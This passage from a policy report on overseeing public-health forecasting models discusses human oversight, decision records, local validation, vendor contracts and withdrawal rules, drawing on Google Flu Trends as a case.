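Most of these rules rely on a person to notice when a system is wrong. Campbell also wants people to keep the final authority, and gives an invented example in which a state's influenza model underestimates admissions after a more severe strain appears. Epidemiologists spot the problem within 48 hours and correct the forecast. Because the case is invented, it illustrates how oversight is supposed to work but is not evidence that it works in practice.

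Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight of government algorithms mostly doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require it and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask. The experiments in the previous section give his argument considerable support.

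Green's second objection is that oversight rules can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty tool because a person is officially in charge of it. When the tool fails, the blame falls on that person rather than on the leaders who bought it or the company that built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The analyst in the missed surge is in that position.

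The AI Act could add to this problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* observes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. An analyst who skipped a step in a long manual could take the blame for a badly designed screen.

Epidemic forecasts are plausibly easier to oversee than most of the tools in this research, because officials often have days to decide and may have information the model lacks, as the analyst did. However, nobody has tested this with real forecasts.

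Defenders of the current rules can also point out that human approval no longer exempts a system from them. Under both the OMB memorandum and the Commission's draft examples, a system can be in the strictest category even if a person makes the final decision. This weakens the criticism that human oversight is used to excuse bad tools, but the rules still count oversight as a safeguard without requiring proof that it works.

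Someone has to make the decision even if the forecast is perfect. Postponing surgery, for example, helps influenza patients at the expense of surgical patients, and an accurate forecast can't show whether that is fair. An accountable official should make that choice and explain it.

Green's own proposal is compatible with this. He would require the agency to show that an algorithm suits the job and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review before using the system. This process would be slow in an emergency, so an agency should complete it beforehand. If it needs a tool at short notice, it could approve the tool for a few weeks, with a fixed end date.

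Green is right that agencies should not rely on reviewers to catch errors without testing whether they can, but catching errors is a separate job from being responsible for the decision. An agency can publish the share of faulty forecasts that its reviewers catch in the practice sessions described earlier. If they catch three in ten, the agency needs other protection against the remaining seven, and disciplining a reviewer for missing one would be unfair.

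### A named owner and a written record

The decision owner is the person who can order the action, receives the forecast in time and will explain the decision afterwards. In the missed surge, this is the operations director. The owner needs a deputy and the authority to act when the trigger has not been met or hold off when it has. If only a governor can act, the governor is the decision owner, and the health official who briefs the governor is responsible for the advice.

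The agency should also name one person responsible for each earlier step, including someone at the supplier who must report missing data and someone at the vendor who must report changes to the software. Campbell suggests a similar division of work, in which developers document a model's limits, agencies validate the model, and elected officials set the rules and provide the money.

Each time a forecast could affect a decision, the owner should record how it did so. For the missed surge, a good record might have read:

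In one example, the operations director is responsible for a decision, made at 11 a.m. on 8 January, to postpone non-urgent surgery. The 6 January forecast, which used data to 2 January, gave a 12% chance of more than 1,500 admissions on 17–23 January, below the 20% trigger. However, half of the eastern hospitals' records were missing, which probably made the forecast too low, and two eastern hospitals said their wards were filling up. The decision is to be reviewed on 13 January, when the next forecast arrives.

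The record takes a few minutes to complete, and writing its first line would have exposed the problem. The owner should complete it before anyone knows the outcome and keep a copy of the forecast and its data, because later corrections will change the figures. Decisions not to act also need a record, because without one nobody could tell whether the director had considered the phone calls or never heard about them.

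People can also start filling in a form without thinking. Campbell cites research suggesting that formal governance doesn't automatically improve results, and no trial appears to have tested whether records like this one lead to better decisions about epidemics. The stronger argument for such records is that they let people find out what went wrong.

### Local accuracy and the people surveillance misses

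An agency should test a forecasting model on its own region's past data, as the data stood at the time, before relying on the model's forecasts. Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, two US physicians, made a broader version of this recommendation in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they argue that public-health systems are adopting AI haphazardly and without adequate vetting, and they want it validated for each population. Many of their examples are chatbots and health apps, but a forecasting model can also do well nationally and badly in one place.

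An average can hide a model's poor calibration in some districts. Suppose 80% of a state's districts are urban and 20% are rural. If the model's 90% ranges contain the true number 95% of the time in urban districts but only 70% of the time in rural ones, the overall figure is exactly 90%. The model looks perfectly calibrated, even though rural hospitals see numbers outside the range three times as often as they should.

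Campbell therefore recommends reporting accuracy separately by place, age, ethnicity, income and other characteristics, with a minimum standard for every group. This is good advice where there are enough cases. In a small county, one bad week can make a sound model appear to fail, so the agency may need to pool several seasons or several similar counties.

A more serious problem is that accuracy tests cannot show that people are missing from the data. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts need hospital care for influenza. In the first district, 90 of them get it, and in the second, only 45 do, because the hospital is far away and many people have no insurance. A model that predicts 90 and 45 admissions will get a perfect score. An agency that distributes nurses by that forecast will send twice as many to the first district, although the need is the same.

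Campbell describes a real case of this kind, which Obermeyer and colleagues found in a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' health risks. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. US hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To find such gaps, an agency needs information that doesn't depend on people reaching a hospital, such as death registrations, household surveys, wastewater samples and reports from community clinics. Each of these has its own gaps. Wastewater sampling, for example, misses homes with septic tanks. If two districts have similar levels of virus in their wastewater but one has half the admissions, someone should find out why before using admissions to allocate staff. Campbell also recommends paid community advisory boards with real decision-making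 power. Their members may already know why admissions differ.

Campbell warns that a July 2025 presidential order limits such analyses in federal AI because it restricts diversity and equity frameworks in models that federal agencies buy. However, the OMB memorandum still requires an impact assessment to cover unlawful discrimination, and checking whether a forecast is worse in rural areas is an ordinary test of accuracy.

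### What to put in a vendor's contract

An agency that hasn't secured access in its contract may have to rely on the vendor's goodwill. HHS's plan for bringing its AI tools into compliance included asking vendors to "voluntarily take appropriate action", such as updating documents or testing. A vendor can refuse such a request or charge for the work.

OMB advises federal agencies to use contracts to keep sufficient rights to government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from using the data to improve commercial products without permission. For a forecasting system, an agency should also ask for:

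- a copy of every forecast as the vendor first issued it, with the data behind it
- a figure for missing data on the same screen as the forecast
- notice before any change to the model, and a comparison of the old and new versions on past seasons
- a warning within one working day when the vendor finds an error
- the right to have an outside expert test the system and publish the results
- all records in a usable format when the contract ends

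When a vendor refuses to reveal its code, OMB's memorandum requires the agency to test the system from outside, for example by giving the vendor evaluation data and checking the results. These tests can show how accurate a model is but not why it fails, so access to the code or an independent audit is worth paying for if the forecast will trigger expensive actions.

Many agencies use free forecasts from a public hub and have no contract. They can't demand notice of changes, so they should save a copy of each forecast and have a plan for weeks when none appears.

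### Monitoring and withdrawal

A model that passed its tests can become less accurate when a new strain appears or hospitals change how they report data. Campbell recommends automatic alerts for falling accuracy, regular expert review, criteria for retiring a model, and a system for reporting suspected AI errors, similar to the systems hospitals use for medical accidents.

A simple alert counts how often the true number falls outside the forecast's 90% range. The table shows how two versions would perform if each week's result were independent.

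| Alert | Chance of a false alert (ranges right 90% of the time) | Chance of detecting a decline (ranges right 70% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses in 8 weeks | 4% | 45% |
| 7 or more misses in 30 weeks | 3% | 84% |

The longer test is more reliable, but it takes 30 weeks, which is a whole winter. The shorter test is better for deciding when to investigate than for deciding when to withdraw the forecast. Both will give more false alerts than the table shows, because misses tend to cluster and the agency will repeat the test every week.

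Neither alert would have prevented the missed surge, which depended on a single week's data. Preventing it would have required a check for missing records before each forecast. Half of the records were missing for a third of the region's patients, so 83% of the region's records had arrived. A rule that blocked forecasts when fewer than 80% of records had arrived would have let this one through if applied to the region as a whole, but would have stopped it if applied to each district.

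Strict limits can also leave an agency without a forecast. An 80% reporting threshold applied to each state would have suspended the US influenza forecast of 11 November 2026 in the 30 states with low reporting. An agency should test its rule on past seasons to see how often it would have had no forecast.

Google Flu Trends shows what can happen without a rule for withdrawing a model. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate current levels of flu-like illness from people's searches, a week or two before official figures came out. The model badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were about twice as high as the CDC's.

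*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At least 12 of those 100 weeks must have been consecutive, because only eight other weeks separate them. A rule to review the model after eight consecutive errors in the same direction would therefore have been triggered.

The review would have found that a simple projection from CDC's older figures was more accurate than the model. It would also have found that combining the search data with CDC's figures was more accurate than using either alone, so a model withdrawn as the basis for decisions may still be worth keeping as an input.

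Lazer and colleagues suggested that changes to Google's search engine had probably contributed to the errors in Google Flu Trends. Google had not published the search terms behind the estimates, so outsiders could not fully check them. It stopped publishing new estimates in August 2015. The CDC had kept its own surveillance running throughout, so officials still had flu data to use.

A withdrawal rule for the region could read:

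> The head of surveillance suspends the trigger within one working day if the forecast's average error over ten weeks exceeds the error from carrying the latest count forward, or if any district has sent less than 80% of its records. Until the forecast is back in use, the operations director decides from current counts and a daily call to the six largest hospitals. The forecast returns after a data failure once the records have arrived, but after an accuracy failure it returns only when a reviewer who did not build it has signed the test results.

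Comparing a forecast with one from a simple method matters because a new strain may make every forecast less accurate, and an agency gains nothing by switching to one that is even less accurate.

The agency also needs to tell users about the withdrawal. The survey described earlier showed that people may still name Google Flu Trends as a data source after it has gone offline. The agency should replace the old page with a dated notice, contact everyone whose plans include the trigger and ask them to confirm what they will use instead.
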